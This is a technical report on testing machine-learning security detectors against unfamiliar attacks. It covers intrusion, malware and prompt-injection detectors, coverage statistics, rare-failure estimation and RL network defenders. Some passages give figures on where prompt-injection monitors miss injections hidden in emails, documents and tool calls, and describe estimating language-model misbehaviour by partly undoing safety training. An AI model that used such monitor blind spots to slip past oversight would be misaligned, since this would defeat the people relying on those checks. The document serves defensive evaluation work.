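Researchers had found a similar problem in industrial security four years earlier. Developers of detectors for industrial control systems had reported detection rates above 99%, and often presented their detectors as able to catch new attacks. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested the claim about new attacks on 274,628 network packets recorded from a gas pipeline system built for research. The recordings included 35 types of attack in seven categories. They used three existing detectors: a random forest, which combines many decision trees; a support vector machine, which draws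 a boundary between benign and malicious examples; and a neural network that processes sequences.

In their first experiment, Kus and colleagues removed one attack type or category from training and tested the detectors on it. Recall fell to between 3.2% and 14.7% for some types. When they left out the category of malicious parameter commands, the random forest's recall on it dropped from 97.8% to 2.2%. Precision barely changed, so a team monitoring only precision would have missed the drop. But the random forest still caught 100% of the attacks that used unusual function codes, the numbers that tell a device what to do.

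In their second experiment, they trained each detector on a single attack type or category instead of leaving one out. A random forest trained only on one kind of false pressure reading caught 55.0% of another kind, almost the same as the 55.8% it had caught when only that other kind was missing from training. The detectors had learned what particular attacks looked like, and they caught a new attack when it resembled one they had been trained on.

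Human categories didn't predict well which attacks would resemble each other. One attack in the pressure category sent believable values such as 7.52, while others in that category sent 0 or 6.9 × 10^31. Training on the extreme values didn't help the detectors find the believable ones, although a random forest trained on the believable ones did catch the others. An evaluator who leaves out attack types by name should also check which remaining attacks resemble them.

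The study tested three detectors on one dataset. Kus and colleagues asked the developers of four other detectors for their code but didn't get it, and when they tried to rebuild those detectors, they couldn't reproduce the published results. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. One reason may be the widespread problems with dataset diversity that *SoK* (2023) found in a review of 609 publications on industrial intrusion detection.

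The closest recent test uses ordinary network traffic. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, started from a corrected version of CICIDS2017, removed more than 380,000 duplicates, and left out one of six attack families at a time. He set each threshold for 1% false positives on benign traffic and ran everything five times with different random samples. All four detectors caught at least 99.9% of familiar attacks. Their recall on the families left out was much lower:

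| Attack family left out | Random forest | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Average of all six families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

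The averages include botnets and web attacks, which had too few examples to judge separately. AUC was again misleading, since XGBoost had an AUC of 0.949 on port scans it hadn't trained on but caught only 10% of them. Results also varied with the random sample. The random forest caught more than 80% of unfamiliar port scans in two runs and about 25% in the other three, so a single run could have made it look either effective or poor. When Zaro repeated the test on a second dataset, average recall was higher for the tree-based detectors, at 83.3% and 71.0%, but only 28.5% for the convolutional network.

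Zaro originally planned to simulate new attacks by slightly altering known ones, which is easier than finding new ones. Under the moderate changes he considered realistic, the detectors still caught 90.9% to 99.7% of the altered attacks, so this method would have been a poor substitute for leaving out whole families. His work is a single-author preprint, but he published the code and the results of every run.

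In Zaro's test, two anomaly detectors, which don't train on attacks, caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks on average. By contrast, *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that anomaly detectors outperformed ordinary classifiers on attack types left out of training. It used AUC and the false-positive rate at 95% recall, while Zaro used recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The different measures can't fully explain the disagreement, because Zaro's tree-based detectors also had a higher AUC than his anomaly detectors. The datasets and the choice of classifiers probably matter too.

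### Malware detectors on outside datasets

Malware research is well suited to outside tests, because several public datasets describe files with the same 2,381 features. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, a study from the Polytechnic of Porto, trained detectors on two of these, an earlier edition of EMBER from 2018 and a collection called BODMAS. They tested the detectors on four others:

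- TRITIUM has about 37,000 files from 2022, with malware that its creators found in real use.
- INFERNO has 2,864 files, half of them malware made with the tools of security testers who imitate attackers.
- SOREL-20M has about 20 million files from two security companies.
- ERMDS has about 106,000 files and focuses on obfuscation, which means disguising a program's code.

They then added ERMDS to the training data and repeated the tests. The results below are for LightGBM with 384 selected features, the best setup on the ordinary test.

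| Test files | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 1%, ERMDS added to training | Recall at 0.1%, ERMDS added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 97.50% | 91.25% | 96.90% | 89.61% |
| TRITIUM | 96.28% | 81.10% | 95.96% | 77.54% |
| INFERNO | 86.47% | 81.91% | 86.18% | 45.15% |
| SOREL-20M | 35.46% | 14.78% | 6.04% | 0.19% |
| ERMDS | 9.36% | 2.97% | now in training | now in training |

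At a 1% false positive rate, the detector did nearly as well on TRITIUM as on its own sources, so a detector doesn't always fail on an outside dataset. On SOREL-20M, it missed almost two-thirds of the malware at the same false positive rate. Vieira and colleagues partly attribute this to change over time, but SOREL-20M covers 2017 to early 2019 and overlaps with EMBER, and the detector did well on malware from 2022. Differences in how the teams chose, labelled or processed the files seem at least as likely to be the cause.

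Adding obfuscated files to the training data lowered recall by only 0.6 points on the ordinary test at 1% false positives, but by 29 points on SOREL-20M. Even with the best detector for that dataset chosen after the fact, recall fell from 54.64% to 25.40%. A team that added the files to close the gap on obfuscated malware could therefore have created a larger gap on other data, and would hardly have seen it in the ordinary test.

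The INFERNO figures at a 0.1% false-positive rate are uncertain because they rest on only 1,432 benign files. That rate allows only one or two false alarms, so a couple of unusual files could account for much of the drop from 81.91% to 45.15%.

The ERMDS results also show how misleading F1 can be. The F1 was 83.7%, even though the AUC was 0.55, barely better than chance. A detector that flagged every file would get about the same F1 if 72% of the files were malicious. The study lists only 28% as malicious, but at that share an AUC of 0.55 rules out such a high F1, so the malicious and benign counts are probably swapped.

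### Intrusion detectors on other networks

Detectors generally perform worse on networks other than the one they were trained on. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small detectors on traffic from one set of industrial devices and tested them on two other networks, Gotham and WUSTL. F1 was about 0.97 on the original network, 0.18 to 0.28 on Gotham, and 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL.

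A decision tree caught 97.6% of the attacks on WUSTL, but its accuracy there was 7.8%, which implies that it also flagged about 99% of the benign traffic. Measuring only recall would have missed this failure. The tree's most influential feature was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of the attack traffic it trained on but in less than 0.5% of attack traffic on either of the other networks. The researchers had already replaced exact port numbers with broad ranges to prevent this kind of shortcut, but the detectors relied on the ranges instead.

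Networks often record different information, so these tests can use only the features that the datasets share. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, with only seven features in common. One simple model trained on UNSW-NB15 had a recall of 5.41% on the other dataset. Part of that failure may come from the missing features. To check this, an evaluator should also test the detector on its original network using only the shared features. Hakim and colleagues did this with 16 features and got an F1 of 0.97, which shows that those features were enough on the original network. The check is less convincing for WUSTL, where four of the 16 features were unavailable and the team filled them with zeros.

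Retraining a detector with a little local data sometimes helps. When Hakim and colleagues retrained the decision tree with 14,805 labelled examples from Gotham, its F1 score on Gotham rose from 0.170 to 0.638. One of the neural networks didn't improve at all with the same data, so a vendor's promise to adapt a detector to a customer's network also needs testing.

### Objections to these tests

Leaving out a source is often a harsher test than real use, because the company's final detector will train on every source and most attacks will resemble old ones. The ordinary test is still useful for those attacks. But the company can't rely on most attacks staying familiar, because attackers can switch methods just as they can switch to the old gateway.

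Testing on a dataset left out of training can also be too easy. Fomin points out that it understates the problem when the datasets share collection methods, and that it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector. About 10% of his prompts, all benign, had exact copies in other datasets, so the training data still included some prompts from the dataset left out.

Datasets also define attacks differently, which complicates these tests. Fomin counted requests for harmful information as malicious, and a detector from the company ProtectAI caught 0% of them. ProtectAI built the detector to find prompt injections, which plain requests for dangerous information are not, so this result is weak evidence of the detector's quality. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) used two network datasets that shared so few attack types that it could only compare attacks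 as a whole with benign traffic. Before counting misses as failures, an evaluator should read a sample of them and check that the company using the detector would want an alarm in those cases.

The number of sources usually limits precision more than the number of examples. Fomin's six all-malicious datasets contain 23,120 prompts, and his Llama detector's recall on them was 90.8%, 42.8%, 98.9%, 71.4%, 79.4% and 55.8%. The average is 73%. If all the prompts were independent, the margin of error would be about half a point. But to predict recall on a new dataset, what counts is how much the results vary between datasets:

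margin of error = *t* × *s* / √*K*

Here *K* is the number of sources, *s* is the standard deviation of their results (21 points), and *t* is a factor that is larger when there are fewer sources (2.57 for six). The margin is 22 points, so the average recall over similar datasets could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 95%. Recall on a single new dataset could fall outside that range. With 24 equally varied datasets, the margin would be about 9 points, even if each dataset had only enough prompts to measure recall.

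The login company has only four sources, so an average over them would mean very little. It should set a minimum recall for each source and investigate any source whose recall is lower, starting with the staged attacks and the decoy server.

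## Finding rare states and testing enough cases in them

A detector can meet the minimum recall for every source and still have a blind spot, because recall on a source averages over the states in that source. If one of the 60 attacks in the branch-office logs came through the old gateway, missing it lowers recall on those logs by less than two percentage points. To find such blind spots, the login company has to list its states and test enough attacks in each one.

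### Rare attacks and rare states

A rare attack has few training examples in any circumstances, while a common attack in a rare state is a familiar method used in unfamiliar circumstances, such as password guessing through the gateway. Suppose the company sees 3,000 attacks in 30 days. Thirty come through the gateway, and another 30 come by ordinary routes from attackers who have taken over the phone number that receives an employee's login codes. The table compares two detectors that each miss 30 attacks.

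| Attack type | Attacks in 30 days | Recall of a detector that misses every hijacked number | Recall of a detector that misses every gateway attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | 1,800 | 100% | 99% |
| Password guessing | 1,170 | 100% | 99% |
| Hijacked phone number | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| All attacks | 3,000 | 99% | 99% |

Recall by attack type clearly shows the failure on hijacked numbers. The gateway failure lowers recall on each common type by only one point, so it looks like ordinary error. Averaging the three types with equal weight doesn't reveal the gateway failure either, since that detector still averages 99%, compared with 67% for the detector that fails on hijacked numbers.

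Averaging recall with equal weight for each family can reveal a malware classifier's failures on rare families. Joyce and colleagues trained a model to identify which of 2,358 families a malicious file belonged to. Its recall was 68.0% when every file counted equally and 39.8% when every family did. They attributed the difference mainly to a lack of training data for the smaller families. Averaging by family wouldn't reveal failures on PDFs from a common family, because most of that family's files would be other types.

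### Listing the states

The inventory has six steps:

1. List the factors that can change how an attack looks to the detector. For logins, they might include the route, account type, time of day, device type, language and country. Divide numerical factors into a few ranges.
2. Count the training examples for every pair of values, such as "gateway" and "night", with separate counts for attacks and benign sessions. Do the same for triples if there is enough data.
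3. Mark the cells (pairs or triples) that have no examples as empty and those with only a few, say under 30, as thin.
4. Rank these cells by how easily an attacker can reach them.
5. Stage attacks in the highest-ranked cells, using several tools and settings.
6. Report recall and the false-positive rate for each cell, along with the number of tests.

A cell ranks high if an attacker can reach it just by waiting for a certain time of day or changing a setting such as the browser's language. The gateway is harder to reach because the attacker has to find it, and reaching an administrator's account requires that administrator's password. If two cells are equally easy to reach, the company should start with the one where a missed attack would do more damage.

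Past attacks are a poor guide to this ranking, because a cell with no recorded attacks may be one where the detector misses them all. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also notes that attackers look for rare inputs to find vulnerabilities.

### Combinatorial coverage

Testing pairs and triples of values is a compromise, because testing every full combination is often impractical. Ten factors with four values each produce 720 pairs of values, 7,680 triples and more than a million full combinations, but each test covers 45 pairs at once. Kuhn and colleagues cite a series of studies that found most software failures come from one or two factors, and progressively fewer from three or more. It is uncertain how far this applies to learned detectors, which can combine hundreds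 of features.

Combinatorial coverage measures how many of these combinations a dataset contains. For combinations of *t* factors, it is:

coverage = different *t*-way combinations in the data / all valid *t*-way combinations

In NIST's example, a system has four components that can each be on or off. The six pairs of components have four possible settings each, for a total of 24 combinations. A small set of tests contains 19 of them, so its coverage is 79%. Coverage usually falls quickly as the combinations include more components. Tests written by hand by engineers at the train manufacturer Bombardier Transportation covered 78.6% of pairs on average, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations.

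Suppose the login company has rebuilt its training set with 1,000 attacks and counts them by route, account type and time of day:

| | Staff | Administrator | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary login | 930 | 50 | 748 | 232 |
| Old gateway | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Day | 720 | 48 | | |
| Night | 230 | 2 | | |

Ten of the 12 pairs occur at least once, so coverage is 83%. The two missing pairs are gateway logins to administrator accounts and gateway logins at night. Counting single values would not have revealed either gap, because the data contains 20 gateway attacks, 50 attacks on administrators and 232 attacks at night.

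The pair of administrator and gateway is valid if the gateway would accept an administrator's password, because an attacker can then create that state even if the company's administrators never use the gateway.

The 83% coverage figure is also too generous for a learned detector. Lanus, Lee and colleagues at Virginia Tech and NIST (2025) explain that many faults in ordinary software are deterministic, so testing a combination once is enough to reveal such a fault. A learned model's behavior depends on how often a combination occurs in its training data, and a single occurrence may have no effect. If the company requires at least 30 attacks per pair, coverage falls to seven of the 12 pairs, or 58%. In a pilot study on one public dataset, the team found that uneven counts could improve or worsen performance, and adding more data didn't necessarily fix the problem. The company can therefore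 use the counts to decide where to test, but not as a substitute for testing.

### Comparing training data with the cases met in use

An evaluator can also ask which combinations occur in live traffic but not in training. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure for this:

share missing = combinations in live traffic but not in training / combinations in live traffic

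Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried this method on images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. Four factors described each image: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on another network's map of image shapes. An image counted as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of factor values was missing from the training data.

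| Rotation | Images uncovered | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images | Share of pairs missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.6% | 96% | 81% | 7% |
| 45° | 17% | 49% | 18% | 10% |
| 90° | 32% | 21% | 9% | 9% |

Accuracy was much lower on uncovered images at every angle, so the method finds difficult cases. The overall share of missing pairs was far less useful, because it stayed between 5% and 10% at all six angles while accuracy on all images fell from 95% to 17%. Cody and colleagues emphasise the reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, which rose steadily as accuracy fell. But accuracy was low even on covered images at the larger angles, so a high coverage score is weak evidence that a model will work.

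The choice of factors also mattered a lot. Coverage did not correlate with error in early experiments that left out the map region, the only factor that changed much with rotation. If the login company left the route off its list of factors, the gateway would never show up as a gap, however carefully the company counted the rest.

Gaps can be harder to fill than to find. When Cody and colleagues continued training the network on uncovered images alone, its accuracy on rotated digits didn't improve. Adding uncovered images to a random sample worsened the results, but adding images from the same regions of the map improved them. If detectors behave the same way, the company should collect attacks from both a thin cell and the states around it.

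After the tests, the same counting can help find the cause of failures. Kuhn and colleagues look for combinations that occur much more often in failing tests than in passing ones. Suppose the login detector misses 40 staged attacks and catches 900. If 18 of the missed attacks and only two of the caught ones came through the gateway at night, that pair is an obvious candidate for the cause. With hundreds of pairs and only 40 misses, some pairs will stand out by chance, so the company should stage new attacks through the gateway at night before concluding that the pair is responsible.

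### How often an unseen state turns up

Even a long inventory leaves out some states. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event falls in a state that hasn't occurred so far:

chance of an unseen state ≈ states seen exactly once / number of events

Suppose the company samples 10,000 sessions and finds 120 states that occur only once. The estimate is 120 / 10,000, or 1.2%, because that is the share of sessions whose state doesn't occur in any of the other 9,999 and so would have been new to the rest of the sample.

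At a million sessions a day, 1.2% is about 12,000 sessions in states that the sample doesn't contain. A larger sample would lower the figure, and a longer list of factors would raise it by dividing the same sessions into more states. The estimate covers only states that are missing entirely, so the gateway would count as seen even if the sample included only one or two of its sessions.

The estimate also assumes that the next session comes from the same process as the sample. That is reasonable for employees, but an attacker can deliberately look for an unfamiliar state. If the attacker succeeds, the chance that the next attack falls in an unseen state is close to 100%, and no count of past sessions would have predicted it. The company can therefore use the 1.2% to forecast false alarms from unfamiliar but harmless sessions, but not to forecast missed attacks.

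### How many attacks to test in each state

If the detector's true miss rate in a state is *m*, the chance that *n* independent tests produce no misses is (1 − *m*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. So if the detector catches all *n* attacks, the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To show at that confidence level that the miss rate is below 1%, the detector must catch all of at least 299 attacks.

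The company's specification requires recall of 90% for ordinary logins, 95% for the gateway and 99% for administrator accounts. The table gives the number of attacks needed to confirm each figure with 95% confidence:

| Misses in the test | 90% recall | 95% recall | 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The company has to choose the row before it starts testing. If testers keep adding attacks until the result looks good enough, the true confidence is lower than 95%. The smallest test often rejects good detectors, so it isn't always the best choice. A detector with a true recall of 99.5% would catch all 299 attacks only 22% of the time.

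Random sampling is a very inefficient way to collect these cases. If the gateway carries 1% of attacks, the company would need about 29,900 attacks to get 299 from the gateway, which is every attack the company receives in ten months. A random test of 200 attacks would contain none from the gateway 13% of the time (0.99^200). Staging 299 attacks through the gateway gives the same bound as testing about 29,900 random ones.

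The more states the company tests, the more likely it is that at least one passes by luck. If 20 states were all exactly at their minimum recall, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed at 95% confidence. To keep that chance at about 5%, the company needs 99.75% confidence in each state, which roughly doubles the number of attacks per state, from 299 to 597.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent, but staged attacks rarely are. Suppose testers write 50 attack templates and make 20 variations of each. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the formula from the data audit gives an effective number of 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 95 tests. Even if the detector catches every attack, the upper bound on its miss rate is then about 3%, ten times the 0.3% that 1,000 independent attacks would give. Adding more variations of the same templates would barely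 help, so the company would need about 157 templates with 20 variations each to reach an effective number of 299.

Published results for rare attack types are often based on far fewer cases. The network model's perfect score on Heartbleed came from as few as three examples, and detecting three out of three only rules out a recall below 37%. That bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test, which is why it didn't hold for the new Heartbleed attacks.

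### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

A tester may want to find an attack that the detector misses or to measure how often it misses attacks, and these goals need different tests. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied both problems with two simulated agents, one that drove a car and one that had to keep a human-like body standing. After 300,000 training episodes, the standing agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A team that tested it 10,000 times would most likely have seen no falls.

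To find failures faster, the researchers trained a second network to predict which starting positions would lead to a fall. The finished agent fell too rarely to learn from, so they trained the network on records of earlier versions, which had fallen more often. They then drew many random starting positions and tested the one with the highest predicted risk. This took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For the driving agent, it took five episodes instead of 1,000. The method depends on earlier versions failing in similar ways to the final one. The login company could try this by keeping early versions of its detector and staging attacks where those versions were weakest.

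One fall in 33 episodes says nothing about how often the agent falls in ordinary use, because the search chose the worst positions on purpose. Uesato and colleagues show that the fastest search, if the tester knew every position's risk, would test the single riskiest position over and over. Importance sampling makes it possible to test mostly difficult cases and still estimate the ordinary rate. The tester chooses difficult cases more often than they occur, then gives each result a weight to compensate:

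weight = share of real attacks in the state / share of tests in the state

Suppose the login company runs 400 tests, half of them through the gateway:

| State | Share of real attacks | Share of tests | Weight | Tests | Misses | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old gateway | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 200 | 60 | 1.20 |
| Other routes | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 200 | 2 | 3.96 |

The estimated miss rate is (1.20 + 3.96) / 400, or 1.29%. The unweighted rate of 62 in 400, or 15.5%, greatly overestimates it. A random sample of 400 attacks would have contained only about four from the gateway, too few to show that the detector misses 30% of gateway attacks.

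The method can fail badly when testers overlook a state. Suppose administrator logins at night also account for 1% of attacks, the detector misses them all, and testers give them only one test in 1,000, so each miss has a weight of 10. In a run of 400 tests, there is a 67% chance that no such test occurs, which makes the estimate a full percentage point too low. If one does occur, it adds 2.5 points instead of 1, so the estimate is right on average but wrong in every run. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a mathematical example with three separate regions of failure, where adaptive methods can easily miss the third.

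Several recent papers apply these ideas to language models. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three models school maths problems made from templates, with about 100,000 versions of each template. Failures were highly concentrated. On one template, about 82% of a model's failures occurred when a certain fraction in the problem was 2/7. The team first sampled versions at random, then repeatedly raised the probability of sampling values that had appeared in failures, and used importance sampling to correct the final estimate. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision. Two models with accuracy above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on the same template.

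Kim and colleagues used maths problems rather than attacks, and left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. The savings may be smaller for a detector whose misses are rarer or more scattered. Still, the result is a good reason to check single factors first, because one value of one factor can account for most of the failures.

Other methods are designed for even rarer events. *SCARCE* (2026) reports that direct testing takes about 10 million runs to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10%. It builds on subset simulation, which divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can be divided into five steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10, and each step needs far fewer runs.

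*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates how often a language model still misbehaves after safety training. The method partly reverses that training so that failures become common, measures how often they occur, and extrapolates back to the safety-trained model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs and a scan of unlabelled ones, it could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. This is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, but not to confirm that a system meets an exact limit. The method also needs the model's output probabilities from before and after safety training, which companies that buy a detector usually won't have.

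Each of these estimates is an average over an assumed mix of cases. The company can use 1.29% to predict how many attacks it will miss next month if attackers keep their current habits. If all attackers move to the gateway, the miss rate will be 30%, so the company should publish the two recall figures alongside the average.

### Evasive malware by file type

On EMBER2024's challenge set of malware that antivirus products missed at first, the drop in AUC was much larger for some file types than the overall figure suggests:

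| File type | Share of training files | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, challenge files | AUC, challenge files, detector for that type only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 59% | 0.998 | 0.966 | 0.969 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 20% | 0.998 | 0.942 | 0.950 |
| Windows, .NET | 10% | 0.997 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Android | 8% | 0.973 | 0.870 | 0.910 |
| PDF | 2% | 0.988 | 0.780 | 0.907 |
| Linux | 1% | 0.989 | 0.898 | 0.931 |

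The three rarest types, Android, PDF and Linux, had the lowest scores. For PDFs, the chance that a random benign file outscored a random evasive one rose from about 1% to 22%. Rarity may not be the only cause, because these three are also the types for which most of the detector's features are always zero. But the detector trained only on PDFs, with the same features and no additional files, did much better on evasive PDFs. That suggests that training on all types together had given PDFs too little weight.

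Evasive files may also be more common among the rare types. PDFs made up 2% of the training files but about 13% of the challenge set, and Linux files made up 1% and 6%. The researchers selected the two sets differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The Android results show the risk of choosing a detector for a state by its AUC. The Android-only detector had a higher AUC than the detector trained on all types (0.910 against 0.870) but a much lower area under the precision-recall curve (0.237 against 0.764). Only about 1% of the files in this test were malicious, so an area of 0.764 is possible only if the detector ranks many of the evasive apps above nearly all the benign ones. Unless one of the published figures is a misprint, the detector trained on all types would probably catch more evasive apps at a false-positive rate that a security team could accept.

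*Toward Robust Malware Detection* (Huynh, Huynh and Trinh, 2026) recommends reporting results on evasive or packed files separately from the ordinary test results, and measuring recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. A team that handles several file types should do this for each type.

### Prompt detectors by language, length and input type

A detector for malicious prompts needs an inventory with different factors, including the text's language, length and source. If a detector was trained mostly on English, its training data may include few attacks in other languages. A detector that reads only a fixed amount of text can't catch an instruction placed past that limit. An instruction hidden in an email or a tool's output also looks different from one that a user types.

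If a company's assistant handles six languages, four ranges of length and three sources of text, there are 72 full combinations, and testing 59 attacks in each would take 4,248 attacks. Testers can instead choose 24 combinations that include each of the 54 possible pairs of values at least once. Running 59 attacks in each of the 24 tests every pair at least 59 times with only 1,416 attacks. This smaller test could miss a blind spot that requires a particular language, length and source together, because it leaves 48 combinations untested.

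Fomin provides some evidence that recall depends on the source of the text. Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model used as a judge, caught 85.8% of openly harmful requests but only 21.5% of attacks in tool calls and 7.1% of injections hidden in emails and documents, while flagging 4.4% of benign prompts. ProtectAI's injection detector caught only 8% of the hidden injections. The judge's overall recall would be 70% if 80% of attacks were harmful requests and the rest were hidden injections, but 23% if those proportions were reversed.

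False positives varied just as widely. With the most sensitive version of its instructions, the judge had an average false positive rate of 18.9%, but the rate was 40.6% on OpenOrca, a public set of general requests, and 91.1% on the harmless emails in BIPIA, a dataset of injections hidden in other text. A company that used this judge to screen email would have to review almost every message. Fomin's own detector did worst on the Enron emails, but flagged only 0.4% of prompts in one benign dataset and 7.6% in another.

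Design choices can also move a blind spot from one state to another. When Fomin's detector read the language model's activations at the end of the user's message, it caught 71% of a set of email injections and 43% of a set of harmful requests. When it read them just before the model's reply, it caught 29% of the email injections and 65% of the harmful requests. A team that compared the two versions only by average recall would miss this trade-off.

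## Testing automated network defenders against attackers they did not train on

The detectors described so far only raise alarms. Researchers are also developing automated defenders that decide which machines on a network to inspect, restore or isolate. The main training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender trained this way that runs on a live network, so almost all the evidence comes from simulations and small test networks.

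### How a defender produces its own training data

A simulation runs in steps. At each step, the defender receives an observation, such as recent alerts from each machine, and chooses an action. The simulated attacker and ordinary users act too, and the simulator returns a reward, for example −1 for each machine the attacker controls. A few hundred steps make up an episode. Training adjusts the defender's policy, the function that turns observations into actions, to increase the average over many episodes of:

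return = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward at the first step, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.

The defender and the simulated attacker generate the training data as they interact, so with a single scripted attacker, all of it comes from one source. Suppose the login company trains a program to respond to alarms by locking accounts or demanding a second factor, and the scripted attacker always starts with a stolen staff password on the ordinary login page. Even a million simulated attacks would then include none through the old gateway.

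A defender that has learned to restore the first infected machine quickly also rarely sees an attacker get any further, so it gets little practice at handling attacks when that early response fails. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a related problem in which a defender whose reward depends only on bad outcomes learns less as it improves, because those outcomes become rare.

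### The audit of CAGE 4

CAGE 4, the simulation for a competition that ended in 2024, is the standard benchmark for teams of learned defenders. Five programs protect a simulated company network for 500 steps. They lose points when simulated employees lose work or can't reach a service, and when the attacker completes a damaging action. The best possible score is zero. A defender that does nothing averages −6,592.68, and the competition's winner scored −113.81.

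Rice and colleagues tested two defenders whose developers had released the trained models: KEEP, which came fifth in the competition, and H-MARL Expert, which came out later. They reproduced both published scores to within a few points. Then they altered the scripted attacker by hand. The altered attacker had the same actions but chose them with different probabilities, and it was more likely to target machines it already controlled. Each defender faced both attackers in the same 100 scenarios. Against the altered attacker, H-MARL Expert's average score fell from −136.43 to −842.76 and KEEP's from −187.32 to −1,115.65, so each lost about six times as many points.

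The researchers also tested KEEP against intermediate versions of the altered attacker and eight other scripts:

| Attacker | KEEP's average score |
|---|---|
| Easiest of the eight other scripts | −98.52 |
| Standard script | −187.32 |
| Hardest of the eight other scripts | −205.66 |
| New action probabilities only | −316.62 |
| New probabilities and half the preference for controlled machines | −773.08 |
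| New probabilities and the full preference | −1,115.65 |

Seven of the eight other scripts were easier for KEEP than the standard one. A team that tested only those eight would have concluded that KEEP performs well against new attackers. Most of the damage came from changing which machines the attacker chose, although its list of actions stayed the same.

Any defender would have some of the extra loss, because Rice and colleagues designed the altered attacker to do more damage. But much of the loss was avoidable, at least with perfect information. When they added a supervising program that could see exactly which machines the attacker controlled and made the defender restore them, KEEP recovered 67% of its extra loss and H-MARL Expert recovered 59%.

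Further training against the altered attacker helped much less. Three copies of KEEP that continued training against it improved by about 26, 72 and 109 points, compared with the 928 points KEEP had lost. Longer training might help more.

### What the CAGE 4 score measures

Each order to restore a machine subtracts one point from the score, a penalty that the benchmark's reward tables don't list. Under the standard attacker, KEEP gives about 77 such orders per episode and H-MARL Expert about 37, so the penalty makes up 41% of KEEP's loss and 27% of H-MARL Expert's, and about 40 of the 51 points between them. Without the penalty, the altered attacker multiplied KEEP's loss by about 9.5 and H-MARL Expert's by about 8, so the sixfold figures understate how much worse the rest of the score became.

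The simulator also ignores any order a defender gives while its previous action is still running, but it deducts the penalty for a restore order even when it ignores the order. Both published defenders check whether they are busy before acting. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check, its score fell from −136.43 to −282.41, even though the actions it carried out and the events on the network were the same in all 100 episodes.

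KEEP's scores also vary by chance. It samples its actions from learned probabilities, and this sampling accounts for about 89% of the variation between its episodes. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6 points against the standard attacker and 32 against the altered one, which is far too small to explain a drop of 928 points. But the competition's top two entries were less than 5 points apart, so if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, their order could be due to chance.

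Scores also vary between training runs. The researchers repaired faults in KEEP's training program and trained three new copies from scratch, whose final scores were −190, −219 and −317. A good score for one released model therefore doesn't show that the same method will produce another good model.

### Attackers trained against a particular defender

*TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate attackers. A model with 7 billion parameters generated a plan, a second model turned it into a program, and the program ran against a defender in simulation. The results served as the reward for training the first model. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each defender and tested it on new random scenarios.

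| CAGE 4 defender | Score, standard attacker | Score, trained attacker | Extra points lost | Reported worsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202.34 | −2,083.68 | 1,881 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | −132.63 | −849.85 | 717 | 541% |
| Another version of H-MARL | −940.87 | −2,241.72 | 1,301 | 138% |
| MARL, a simpler team of defenders | −171.09 | −1,716.73 | 1,546 | 903% |

Scores worsened by an average of 628%. In CyberWheel, another network simulation, where good defence earns a positive score, the defender's score fell by more than 99%, from 4,574.59 to 35.70.

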